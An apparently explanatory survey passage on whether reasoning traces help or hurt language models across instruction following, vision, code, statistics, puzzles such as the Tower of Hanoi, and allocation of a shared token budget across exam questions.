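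Senthil Kumar grouped the rules after seeing which ones thinking helped or hurt in Qwen3, so the Qwen3 results can't confirm the grouping. An independent test used four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, with the groups fixed in advance. Thinking raised their planning scores by 10.6 to 20.1 points and lowered their precision scores by 5.3 to 9.6. Their average scores on whole prompts stayed level or rose. The boundary between the groups is still uncertain, because Li and colleagues list putting an answer in double quotation marks among the tasks that reasoning helps, while Senthil Kumar found that reasoning hurts it.

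He also tested whether the damage was already present before the model wrote anything. For each rule that a model obeyed in only one mode, he copied parts of its internal state from reading the prompt in the successful mode into the failing run. At least one copy repaired the failure in 52 per cent of precision cases and 31 per cent of planning cases. The copied state contains nothing from the trace, so the planning gains probably depend more on what the model works out while writing the trace. That fits the computational view, since keeping a running count, unlike leaving out commas, takes dependent steps.

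### Palindromes and short programs

Spelling tasks are hard for language models because a single token can contain several letters. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a string reads the same backwards, using 400 English words and 400 random strings. Thinking made Qwen3.6-27B more accurate when the prompt had no worked examples, but less accurate when it had one or four.

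| Examples in the prompt | Direct mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% |

With four examples, the model recognised 90.75 per cent of true palindromes in direct mode and 77.25 per cent in thinking mode. It rejected nearly all the other strings in both modes, so thinking made it reject too many strings. Larni and colleagues suggest that a reasoning trace interferes when the model can already do the task, but that doesn't explain why thinking helped without examples. The examples gave answers without reasoning, which may have led the model to check less carefully in its trace, but the study did not test this. Another model, Gemma4-31B, performed about equally well in both modes.

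In code generation, the loss from reasoning depends on the size of the model. Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, added the comment "Think step by step" to 164 short programming problems. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder model with 1.5 billion weights had its score fall from 64.6 to 49.4 per cent, while the base version's score rose from 9.8 to 23.2 per cent. The instruction-tuned versions with 7 and 14 billion weights showed no significant change.

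The 512-token limit explains only part of the loss in accuracy. With the comment, the small model wrote 112 more tokens on average, and the share of answers cut off by the limit rose from 1.2 to 9.1 per cent. All the cut-off answers failed, but accuracy also fell from 66.7 to 52.3 per cent among answers that were not cut off.

### Looking at pictures

In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models without built-in reasoning on 12 kinds of visual task, telling them either to answer directly or to reason first. Reasoning lowered performance by 4.6 per cent on visual grounding (finding the part of an image that a phrase describes) and by 4.8 per cent on counting objects. It raised performance by 6.1 per cent on mathematics and by 4.9 per cent on questions that involve several images.

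The researchers also tested models trained to reason, and divided each trace into ten parts. The models questioned their own arguments most often around the middle of the trace, while they questioned what they had seen less and less often as it went on. During long traces, their attention also shifted gradually from the image towards their own text. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) adds that in reasoning mode, attention moves to parts of the image that are irrelevant to the question.

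An early mistake about an image is hard to undo. In one case in *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026), a model misread the picture, generated new visual tokens to look at it again, and still failed to correct the error. If the part of the network that encodes the image never captured a detail, more text cannot recover it. In *When Slower Isn't Truer*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report that reasoning models also tend to pursue one interpretation in depth, which works in mathematics but is unreliable when an image is ambiguous.

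Thinking does help with some image tasks. *VisRes Bench* (2025) tests whether models can infer patterns from pictures, and thinking improved every model's results at every level of difficulty. Without it, the open models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Thinking seems to hurt when the answer depends mainly on seeing and to help when the model has to draw an inference from what it saw. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) supports the point about seeing, reporting that reasoning causes a higher share of perception errors on detailed real-world photographs and on images designed to mislead.

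### Numbers that cannot be right

Some weaknesses survive thinking even when the model has the knowledge to avoid them. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source described a sensible method but reported a statistically impossible result: a survey of 2,400 customers with a 95 per cent confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. For a share of 75 per cent, the width should be about

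2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

When asked to review the claim alone, Claude Opus 4.5 always identified this flaw. In the group chat, it gave the impossible figure almost exactly as much weight as a valid one. Pradhan and Goley measured the weight as

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (the source's figure − average of the other sources)

so that 0 means the model ignored the source and 1 means it adopted the source's figure. Averaged over three subject areas, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 for impossible statistics and 0.68 for valid ones.

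The reasoning traces rarely helped. On the customer question, 15 per cent of Opus's traces and 29 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's expressed doubt about the impossible interval. Of those traces, 65 per cent of Opus's and 48 per cent of Sonnet's still endorsed the source. One Sonnet trace described the interval as suspicious and noted that the other sources put the figure near 82 per cent, but settled on 52 to 55 per cent because the analyst with the suspicious interval had claimed 49.

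A general instruction to think critically made no real difference. A checklist naming the exact flaws to look for cut Opus's weight on impossible statistics by 0.39, but also cut its weight on valid ones by 0.18. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, which seems slightly too harsh for Opus, since it ended up giving valid statistics more weight than impossible ones. Three of the other five models gave valid statistics more weight than before, but two of those three also gave more weight to impossible ones.

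### Making a trace longer

To study what longer thinking does, researchers need a way to lengthen a trace, such as effort settings or budget forcing. *s1* (2025), by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, introduced budget forcing, which works on any model whose output the experimenter controls. At the upper limit, the software closes the trace so that the model has to answer, much as Qwen3's limit does. If the model produces the closing marker too early, the software replaces it with the word "Wait", and the model continues, often by checking its work.

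Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning traces. They then made it reason for longer by adding "Wait" when it was about to stop, a method they called budget forcing. This raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50 to 57 per cent, a gain of two problems. Adding "Wait" more times brought smaller gains and eventually sent the model into loops.

Researchers usually plot such results as a scaling curve of accuracy against the number of tokens. The token axis is often logarithmic, so a straight line means that each doubling of tokens adds the same number of points. If a model gains 5 points between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, it needs 2,000 more tokens for the next 5 points and 4,000 more for the 5 after that. A straight line therefore represents rapidly rising token use, as with GPT-6 Astra's effort settings.

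### Why long traces look worse than they are

A curve like this shows the effect of length only if the experimenter sets the length. Many claims about "overthinking", or thinking for too long, are instead based on comparisons of traces whose length was not controlled. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which wrong responses contained 225 per cent more tokens than right ones and switched approach far more often. Hard questions lead to longer traces and more wrong answers, so this pattern would appear even if every extra token helped.

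Here is an invented example in which longer thinking raises accuracy on both easy and hard questions:

| | Short trace | Long trace |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy questions | 90% | 94% |
| Accuracy on hard questions | 30% | 40% |
| Share of these traces on easy questions | 90% | 10% |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 45% |

Anyone who saw only the bottom row would think that long traces cost 39 points.

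Comparing several attempts at the same question controls for differences between questions, but not for differences between attempts. A model may find a good approach immediately on one attempt and get stuck on the next. The second trace will be longer and more likely to end in a wrong answer, but getting stuck may be the cause of both.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, also tried to remove this problem. They sampled 25 models many times on the same questions and paired each short trace with one that followed the same plan but was at least 1.5 times as long. Another language model judged whether the plans matched, without seeing the numbers. In the unpaired traces of Qwen3-4B, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25. Among the pairs, the relationship almost disappeared.

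The table shows how many points of accuracy the longer trace added on MATH-500, with two models judging whether the plans matched.

| Models | Qwen as judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by DeepSeek | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 | −2.4 |

For models without reasoning training, whether the effect is positive or negative depends on the judge, so that row is weak evidence. Longer reasoning did help some of these models on easier school problems, by 7.9 points for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights.

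Wang and Reid then looked at what the extra text contained. They compared longer traces that succeeded where the short one failed with longer traces that failed where the short one succeeded. Restating or elaborating a step never distinguished the two groups. In the DeepSeek models, the successful traces more often verified a result or substituted it back into the problem, and the successful traces in the other reasoning models also verified more often. This is still a correlation, but two simple word counts that didn't use a language model as judge showed the same pattern.

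In a second experiment, the researchers had language models rewrite reasoning traces in a concise and a wordy version with the same facts and calculations. Models usually scored 1 to 4 points higher with the wordy version. The gain was larger when the researchers hid all the numbers, and filler of the same length produced no gain. This doesn't conflict with the filler gains that Baherwani and colleagues reported, because those came from models that had no trace. Together, the results suggest that extra token positions can help a model that has nowhere else to compute, but add little once it has a proper trace.

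Wang and Reid's study shows that longer thinking does little harm when the plan stays the same. Because the study pairs traces by plan, it excludes cases where a model overthinks by dropping a correct plan for a worse one, so it can't rule out that longer thinking sometimes causes this.

### Accuracy that falls as thinking grows

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, by Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues (2025), tested models on tasks designed so that a larger thinking budget might lower accuracy. Some were simple counting questions with distracting details. In one, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given an irrelevant statement about probability, and asked how many fruits it has. Claude models were more likely to use the irrelevant number when they thought for longer. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distraction better but were misled when a question resembled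 a famous puzzle.

Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, and models mostly relied on them when they did little thinking. With more thinking, some models gave more weight to plausible but less useful facts, such as sleep or stress. Including a few examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues used two methods. They set the thinking budget themselves, which is a real intervention, and they also let the model choose how long to think, then sampled several answers to each question and sorted them by length. On logic puzzles, the drop in accuracy was clearer with the second method, as one would expect if models write more when they are stuck. The counting and grading results are better evidence that thinking itself can do harm, because accuracy also fell when the researchers set the budget. But the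 researchers chose these tasks to provoke failure, so the results don't show how often thinking lowers accuracy in ordinary use.

In *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025), Soumya Suvra Ghosal and colleagues added "Wait" again and again on ordinary mathematics problems. Accuracy first rose and then fell. They argue that even the rise can be misleading, because extra thinking makes the answers more varied. Suppose a model's numerical answers scatter around a value that is a distance d from the truth, with a spread of σ. The chance of landing close to the truth is proportional to

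(1/σ) · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

which is highest when σ = d. With d = 2, widening the spread from 1 to 2 more than doubles the chance, and widening it to 8 brings it slightly below where it began. The centre of the answers never moves, so the model hasn't become any better at the problem. Ghosal and colleagues recommend spending the tokens on several shorter attempts in parallel.

Forcing a model to continue may exaggerate the fall in accuracy, though, because a model trained to stop when it is finished has had little training in continuing after repeated "Wait"s. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the Intelligence Index levelled off at higher effort settings but did not fall.

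*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes the usual curve as an inverted U. One explanation, which *The Deterministic Horizon* credits to Wu and colleagues, is that errors build up over the steps. Splitting a task makes each step easier, but each new step is also another chance to slip. Suppose a task has 24 operations, and a step that combines m of them fails with a probability of 1 per cent plus 0.1 per cent times m²:

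| Steps | Operations per step | Chance that a step fails | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 58.6% | 41% |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6% | 83% |
| 8 | 3 | 1.9% | 86% |
| 12 | 2 | 1.4% | 84% |
| 24 | 1 | 1.1% | 77% |

If a stronger model cuts the 0.1 to 0.025, four steps becomes the best of these choices, with a 93 per cent chance of success. This matches Wu and colleagues' finding that the best length shrinks as models improve. However, the calculation leaves out steps that catch earlier mistakes. Such steps raise the chance of success, so the content of the extra steps matters.

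### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known claim that thinking fails on hard problems came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually, and checked every move with a simulator. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

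"The Illusion of Thinking" tested several models on puzzles of increasing size, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. On the smallest puzzles, accuracy was as high or higher with thinking off, and the model used fewer tokens. On medium ones, accuracy was clearly higher with thinking on. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero in both modes. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote shorter reasoning traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't prevent accuracy from falling to zero.

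Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He later said the reply began as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its objections were serious. One was that the required answers could exceed the models' output limit. A tower of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15, and Apple required the model to list them all. At 10 tokens a move, the list for 13 discs would exceed the 64,000-token limit. Some models wrote that the list was too long and stopped, and the simulator counted that as a failure.

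The limit can't explain the whole result, because accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi broke down at around 8 to 10 discs, when the list of moves still fitted easily. All-or-nothing scoring explains more of it, because the score can collapse while the model's skill at each move stays the same. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time completes 8 discs (255 moves) in 77 per cent of attempts, 10 discs in 36 per cent and 12 discs in less than 2 per cent. But constant skill wouldn't make the traces shorter, and it doesn't explain why Claude made many correct moves on the Tower of Hanoi but failed after only a few in River Crossing.

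Lawsen also objected that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving it. The objection is correct, though models also failed on smaller versions that do have solutions.

Lawsen also asked models to write a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, and they did so in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they could produce the method, which appears in many textbooks, but not that they could carry it out move by move themselves, which is what Apple had tested.

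Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, and their results partly support each side. When they used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, a reasoning model solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time so that models didn't have to give one very long answer, but the models still went wrong at about 8 discs.

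Later models can follow a procedure for much longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple running sum and counted how many steps they could complete in one response. GPT-5 with thinking completed more than 1,000, about as many as a 10-disc Tower of Hanoi needs, while large models without thinking completed only a few. Tomlinson and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 serial problems and found that its traces kept growing with problem size while its accuracy stayed nearly perfect. So the collapse was partly due to the limits of early 2025 models.

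Breaking up the work raises the limit further. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025) solved a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave a small model the strategy and the current position, and it made one move at a time without a long reasoning trace. The system sampled each move several times and accepted one only when it led the vote by a large enough margin. Because a person had supplied the method and divided up the task, the result is little evidence of whether a model can find a strategy, but it shows that a system can make errors in carrying one out rare without longer thinking.

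### Losses that training can reduce

Some of the losses come from reasoning on prompts the model would answer better directly, and these are the easiest to reduce. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to decide, for each prompt, whether the model should reason, without changing how it reasons. On IFEval, this raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's score from 79.5 per cent with reasoning to 85.8 per cent, close to the 86.9 per cent it scored without reasoning.

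Models sometimes scored higher when they reasoned and then checked their draft than when they answered directly. Checking raised Qwen2.5-7B from 57.7 to 74.3 per cent, compared with 63.6 for direct answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 92.1 with it. On ComplexBench, a benchmark of instructions with several dependent parts, checking instead lowered DeepSeek-V3 from 71.1 to 65.2. Very small models that couldn't recognise their own mistakes also gained nothing from checking on IFEval, where Llama 3.2 1B fell from 40.7 to 34.9.

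For images, *ThinkWise* (2026) describes training that teaches a model when to think. In a sample of 200 errors from each model, the share due to misreading the image fell by 8.4 per cent and the share due to reasoning that had drifted away from the image fell by 6.1 per cent, while mistakes in reasoning and calculation made up a larger share. Because every sample contained 200 errors, these figures show how the mix of errors changed, not whether the total did. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* also trains a model to choose how to think. It attributes the model's remaining failures mainly to missing knowledge and poor vision, and recommends improving those before trying more elaborate reasoning.

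Models' trust in impossible statistics has been harder to correct. Pradhan and Goley examined models at different stages of training and found that the later stages increased their trust in sources that sound methodical, without teaching them to check the numbers. From the internal states of two open models, they could detect whether a statistic was valid when it appeared alone, but detection fell to chance when the model combined several sources. Longer reasoning traces are unlikely to fix this unless training also rewards a model for acting on the flaws it finds.

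The loss on exact formatting has also persisted. Senthil Kumar found it in all nine models tested, and at every size from 1.7 to 32 billion weights in the Qwen3 family. Outside researchers can't run the same test on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

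## Whether thinking helps a model decide which task deserves effort

A model that thinks too long about a single question wastes tokens. When several questions share one budget, it also loses the points for questions it never reaches. To avoid this, the model must prioritise tasks, and a model that solves problems well may still prioritise badly.

### The value of a computation

In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated thinking as an action that has to justify its cost. A stretch of computation may lead to a better decision, but it uses time that could go elsewhere. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, define the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of deliberating:

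VOC(c) = E[U after c] − U now − cost(c)

Here c is the computation and U is the expected worth of the best answer available. Suppose a question is worth 5 points, and another 1,000 tokens would raise the chance of a right answer from 60 to 70 per cent, an expected gain of 0.5 points. On a 4-point question, the same tokens would raise the chance from 20 to 50 per cent, an expected gain of 1.2 points. Using them on the first question then has a value of 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, even though it makes a right answer to that question more likely.

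With a shared budget, the cost of a token is therefore whatever it could have earned on another question. The earlier formula for the expected total, with value v, tokens e and chance of success p, applies here too. If extra tokens bring steadily diminishing returns, the expected total is highest when

v(i) · p′(i, e(i)) = λ

for every question that gets any tokens. The term p′ is the increase in the chance of success per extra token, so λ is the price of a token in points. A question on which tokens never earn λ should get none at all.

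### Four questions and 10,000 tokens

Partial work on a hard question, such as half a proof, often gets no credit. The model must then choose which questions to attempt within its token budget. Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, after a hiker choosing the most valuable set of objects to carry in a bag that holds a limited weight. Here the objects are questions and the weight limit is the token budget.

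Take an exam with a budget of 10,000 tokens and four questions in this order:

| Question | Points | Tokens needed | Points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8,000 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 5 | 3,000 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 4,000 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 3,000 | 1.00 |

A model that answers the questions in order uses 8,000 tokens on question 1. The remaining 2,000 aren't enough for any other question, so it earns 2 points. A model that chooses questions by points per token skips question 1, answers the other three with exactly 10,000 tokens and earns 12 points.

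Choosing by points per token is a good rule of thumb, but it can fail. A question worth 2 points for 1,000 tokens beats one worth 10 points for 10,000 on this measure, but with the same budget, answering it first leaves too few tokens for the 10-point question. A real model also faces a harder choice than the hiker, because it doesn't know in advance how many tokens a question needs or whether it will get the answer right.

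### Exams with one shared budget

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models exams of this kind. They used problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, to build 50 exams of each length (5, 10 and 20 questions). The prompt contained all the questions with their points, a single token budget for the whole exam and an instruction to maximise the total score. The model could skip questions, answer them in any order or return to them later. Once the budget ran out, the researchers used a separate request to collect the final answers, which didn't count towards the budget.

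The researchers tested seven models: two distilled from DeepSeek-R1, three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights, and preview versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro. Each model saw the same questions in random order, from easiest to hardest, and from hardest to easiest. The researchers also varied how many points each question was worth. They made all questions equal, assigned values from 1 to 15 at random, or gave more points to either the harder or the easier questions.

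To measure effort, they split each trace wherever the model named a question and counted the text that followed toward that question. They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 (exactly opposite orders) through 0 (no relationship) to +1 (the same order). The correlation for position controls for difficulty, and vice versa.

| Correlation of effort with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
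|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

Models spent less effort on later questions, and the drop was larger in longer exams. The number of points a question was worth made almost no difference. Models also tended to work through the questions in the order they appeared on the page, with a correlation of about 0.68 at every exam length.

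Fan and colleagues interpret the difficulty row as a sign that models react to difficulty without planning for it. Models partway through a hard question kept going if they had tokens left, but difficulty had little influence on which question they started first. The five models that the researchers ran themselves made a substantial attempt at 80 per cent of the questions in 5-question exams but only 40 per cent in 20-question exams, where DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 23 per cent.

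Working in order would do no harm if the early questions were the best ones to attempt. To check this, the researchers had each model solve every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens, then divided the question's points by the tokens used. Questions the model got wrong scored zero. They compared the questions each model attempted in the exam with an equally long list of the highest-scoring ones. A model that attempts six questions out of ten at random will, on average, include 60 per cent of the best six. In 10-question exams with random points, the average overlap was 0.59, which is what chance would give. The overlap with the questions at the start of the exam was 0.76. About a third of all tokens went to questions that the model had got wrong when solving them separately with the larger budget.

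One attempt per question is a noisy measure of how much effort the question takes, so even an ideal chooser would not achieve perfect overlap, but it should still do better than chance.

### Telling the model to plan, and changing the points

The researchers also told models that questions differ in difficulty and in the effort they take, and that they should plan how to use that effort wisely. The models then spread their effort over more questions, and in 20-question exams the five locally run models made a substantial attempt at 54 per cent of the questions instead of 40. But the correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08, and the order in which the models solved questions still followed the order on the exam almost as closely as before. A hint that questions could be skipped had a smaller effect, and a hint about rechecking answers had no effect or did slight harm.

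Working in order hurt scores most clearly when the easy questions carried the most points. Going down the list is close to the best strategy when those questions come first. When the researchers put the hard, low-value questions first, the two DeepSeek V4 models still largely worked from the top, so their scores fell by 16 to 19 percentage points on average.

Fan and colleagues conclude that models adapted their strategy little when the order and points of the questions changed. Their results for the five smaller models suggest that this conclusion needs qualifying. The next table shows how closely the order in which models solved the questions matched the order in which they were listed, when the hardest came first. Within each row, only the points change.

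| Model | Hard questions worth more | All worth the same | Easy questions worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 7B | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| R1-distilled, 14B | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55 | 0.26 | −0.25 |

All five models were least likely to answer in page order when the questions worth the most points were at the end, and Qwen3-32B tended to start from the end. It scored about as well with this arrangement as when the easy questions came first. So some models respond to points, at least when points and difficulty line up in an obvious pattern, but they barely respond when points are assigned at random.

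In a second test, the model had to predict the output of short Python functions. The order in which it solved them matched their position almost perfectly (0.99), and its effort was again unrelated to points (0.02).

Some of this behaviour may come from the prompt, which ended by asking models to "think through each question carefully". That could encourage a model to work through the questions in order. The prompt also gave only the total budget, so a model had to estimate how much it had already used.

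The study's main limitation for judging what thinking mode adds is that it had no direct-mode comparison. All seven models wrote reasoning traces, so we can't tell from the results whether thinking made their choices better, worse or no different. We can tell that a long trace isn't enough to produce good choices. None of the models came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and the leading closed models may do better.

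### Plans made before any work begins

In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) tested 20 models on competition mathematics, graduate science, programming and expert questions from many fields. They compared standard and thinking configurations for ten of the models.

The model first attempted every problem separately, and the researchers recorded whether the answer was right and how many tokens the model used. Then the model saw a pool of about 30 problems and a token budget, usually half the tokens it had used on the whole pool. It had to submit an ordered list of the problems to attempt and the number of tokens to give each one. The researchers scored this plan against the recorded results and token counts, without having the model solve the problems again.

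They compared each plan with two references. One was the average result of 1,000 random orderings. The other was the best possible plan for someone who knew all the records, which is the solution of a knapsack problem:

maximise Σ v(i) · y(i) · x(i), with Σ c(i) · x(i) ≤ B

Here x(i) is 1 if the plan includes problem i and 0 if it doesn't, y(i) is 1 if the model had solved it, c(i) is its recorded cost and B is the budget. The efficiency score is

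η = (V − V random) / (V best − V random)

where V is the value the plan earns. If random ordering earns 6 points and the best plan 12, a plan that earns 9 scores 0.5, and one that earns 3 scores −0.5.

The researchers scored every plan under two rules. Under the advisory rule, each problem used its recorded number of tokens, regardless of how many the model had allocated. Under the binding rule, a problem earned credit only if the model had allocated enough tokens, and the full allocation counted against the budget either way. In the four-question exam above, suppose a model picks questions 2, 3 and 4 and allocates 2,500, 3,500 and 4,000 tokens to them. It earns all 12 points under the advisory rule but only the 3 points for question 4 under the binding rule, because the first two allocations are too small.

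Across all 30 configurations and four subject areas, average efficiency was 0.10 under the advisory rule and −0.60 under the binding one. Models chose and ordered problems slightly better than chance, but were very bad at predicting how much reasoning each problem would need. In a related analysis, 80 per cent of the chosen problems were given less than they needed, typically about a quarter of it. Giving each problem the amount of reasoning it was recorded as taking, plus 20 per cent, recovered 89 per cent of the gap between the two rules within the same total budget. Even splitting the budget equally among the chosen problems recovered 57 per cent.

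The figure of −0.60 overstates how poor the model's plan was. The random orderings always used recorded costs, even when the researchers scored the plan under the binding rule, so the rule restricted only the plan. Real solvers can also adapt to a smaller allocation. When three models were told to solve each problem within the allocation they had chosen for it, all three became more accurate, although they stayed within the limit on only 6 to 37 per cent of problems.

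### What changed when thinking was on

Thinking mode generally raised accuracy on the problems but didn't consistently improve the plans. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta give detailed figures for two models in a test of different prompt wordings. This table shows the efficiency of one set of half-budget plans with the standard wording.

| Model | Mode | Advisory rule | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Standard | 0.53 | −0.25 |
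| Kimi K2.5 | Thinking | 0.46 | −0.71 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Standard | 0.38 | −0.16 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Thinking | 0.33 | −0.48 |

Both models scored lower with thinking on. With two other wordings, binding scores were again lower in every case, and advisory scores were lower in three of four cases.

This doesn't show that thinking made the models worse planners, because the solver's mode changed too. In thinking mode, a model had to predict the lengths of thinking-mode solutions, which may be harder to predict. A fairer test would have a model with the same weights plan twice for one set of recorded solutions, once in each mode. The standard configuration also wasn't always a true direct mode. The main requests to GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2.5 left out the effort setting, so those models may still have written reasoning traces.

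Every problem was also worth one point, so the benchmark tests whether a model can judge which problems it can solve and how much effort each will take, but not whether it puts valuable work first.

### Questions that have no answer

The clearest benefit of thinking was that models skipped more unanswerable problems. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta replaced some science questions in the pools with unanswerable ones and measured the share of these that each model left out of its plan. Across the ten models tested in both modes, the average share rose from 26 per cent in standard mode to 47 per cent in thinking mode, with increases for eight of the ten.

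A model could raise this figure by skipping everything, so the researchers also used a score that subtracts the share of answerable questions left out. With thinking, that score rose from 0.14 to 0.45, with gains in all ten models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B left out 76 per cent of the unanswerable questions in standard mode and only 38 per cent in thinking mode. But in standard mode it also left out many answerable questions, so its score still rose with thinking.

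*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) seems to show that training a model to reason can make it worse at deciding which questions to answer. The researchers tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and similar flaws, and recorded whether the model declined to give a definite answer. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science.

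The two results can both be right. Kirichenko and colleagues studied the effect of reasoning training, whereas Al Nazi and Roy Dipta studied the effect of turning on thinking in a model that already had such training. Their tasks also differed, although the unanswerable questions came from the same collection. In the planning task, the prompt stated that the model didn't have to attempt every problem and that each attempt used tokens, so skipping one was a normal move. A model given a single question has to break its usual pattern of answering in order to decline. Training may have strengthened that pattern, since problems with checkable answers rarely reward a model for declining.

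*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this explanation. It reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable, but often fail to abstain when it isn't. A planning prompt may make that information easier for them to use.

A model that is better at detecting unanswerable questions doesn't necessarily assign them fewer tokens. Across all 30 configurations, models planned to use about half their tokens on unanswerable questions, 52 per cent in standard mode and 51 per cent in thinking mode. Those averages include models tested in only one mode, so they are weaker evidence than the ten pairs.

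### Harder questions do draw more tokens

Models do adjust their effort in one respect, by writing longer traces for harder prompts. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of reasoning, found this pattern in essentially every model, with token use growing roughly exponentially with difficulty. Trace length also tracks the time humans take to solve a problem, which again suggests that models put more effort into harder tasks.

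Vankov and colleagues objected that matching trace length to task difficulty may be a habit learned from training examples. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) replies that reinforcement learning also rewards success, so trace length can reflect more than imitation. But those rewards mostly come from problems with checkable answers, and the paper leaves open whether the adjustment carries over to other tasks.

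Prioritising well also means giving harder questions more tokens only while the extra tokens still improve the answer, and giving very few to hopeless questions. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8 per cent on the easiest level to 5.7 per cent on the hardest. Average token use per puzzle rose from about 4,000–11,000 across the models tested to about 20,000–61,000. Even at the low ends of those ranges, GPT-5 would use about 5,000 tokens per right answer on the easiest puzzles and 350,000 on the hardest. That may be acceptable for someone who needs one hard answer, but on a shared budget it would leave too few tokens for the other questions.

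Some models stop sooner when they fail on harder problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) examined failed attempts at research-level mathematics. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens on the easiest level and 73,900 on the hardest, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 31,300 and 19,900. The paper's simplest explanation is that models abandon each line of reasoning faster on hard problems. This would save tokens, but it's hard to tell from length alone whether a model stopped because it estimated that it couldn't solve the problem or because it had no more approaches to try.

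A model can also spend more tokens on the part of a task where reasoning helps less. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on a task like the one Guiomar and colleagues used, with separate stages for gathering evidence and deciding. At high reasoning effort, the model spent about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens per round on gathering evidence and 2,000 to 5,000 on deciding. Yet the extra reasoning brought its decisions 10.9 percentage points closer to the best possible result and its evidence gathering only 3.0 points closer. These figures don't show where additional tokens would have helped most.

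### The case that token use is already rational

In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) judge models more favorably. They draw on resource rationality, the theory that people make good use of limited time and memory when they think. By this standard, a quick, imperfect method can be rational if a better one would take too much time or memory.

The task gives the model a set of on/off switches and a record of trials, each showing the switch settings and an outcome. Two of the switches determine the outcome by a known logical rule, and the model has to find which two. It can test each pair against all the trials, or go through the trials and cross off the pairs that each one rules out. The number of pairs grows from 3 with 3 switches to 120 with 16, which makes crossing off pairs more attractive, although the model then has to keep track of which pairs remain.

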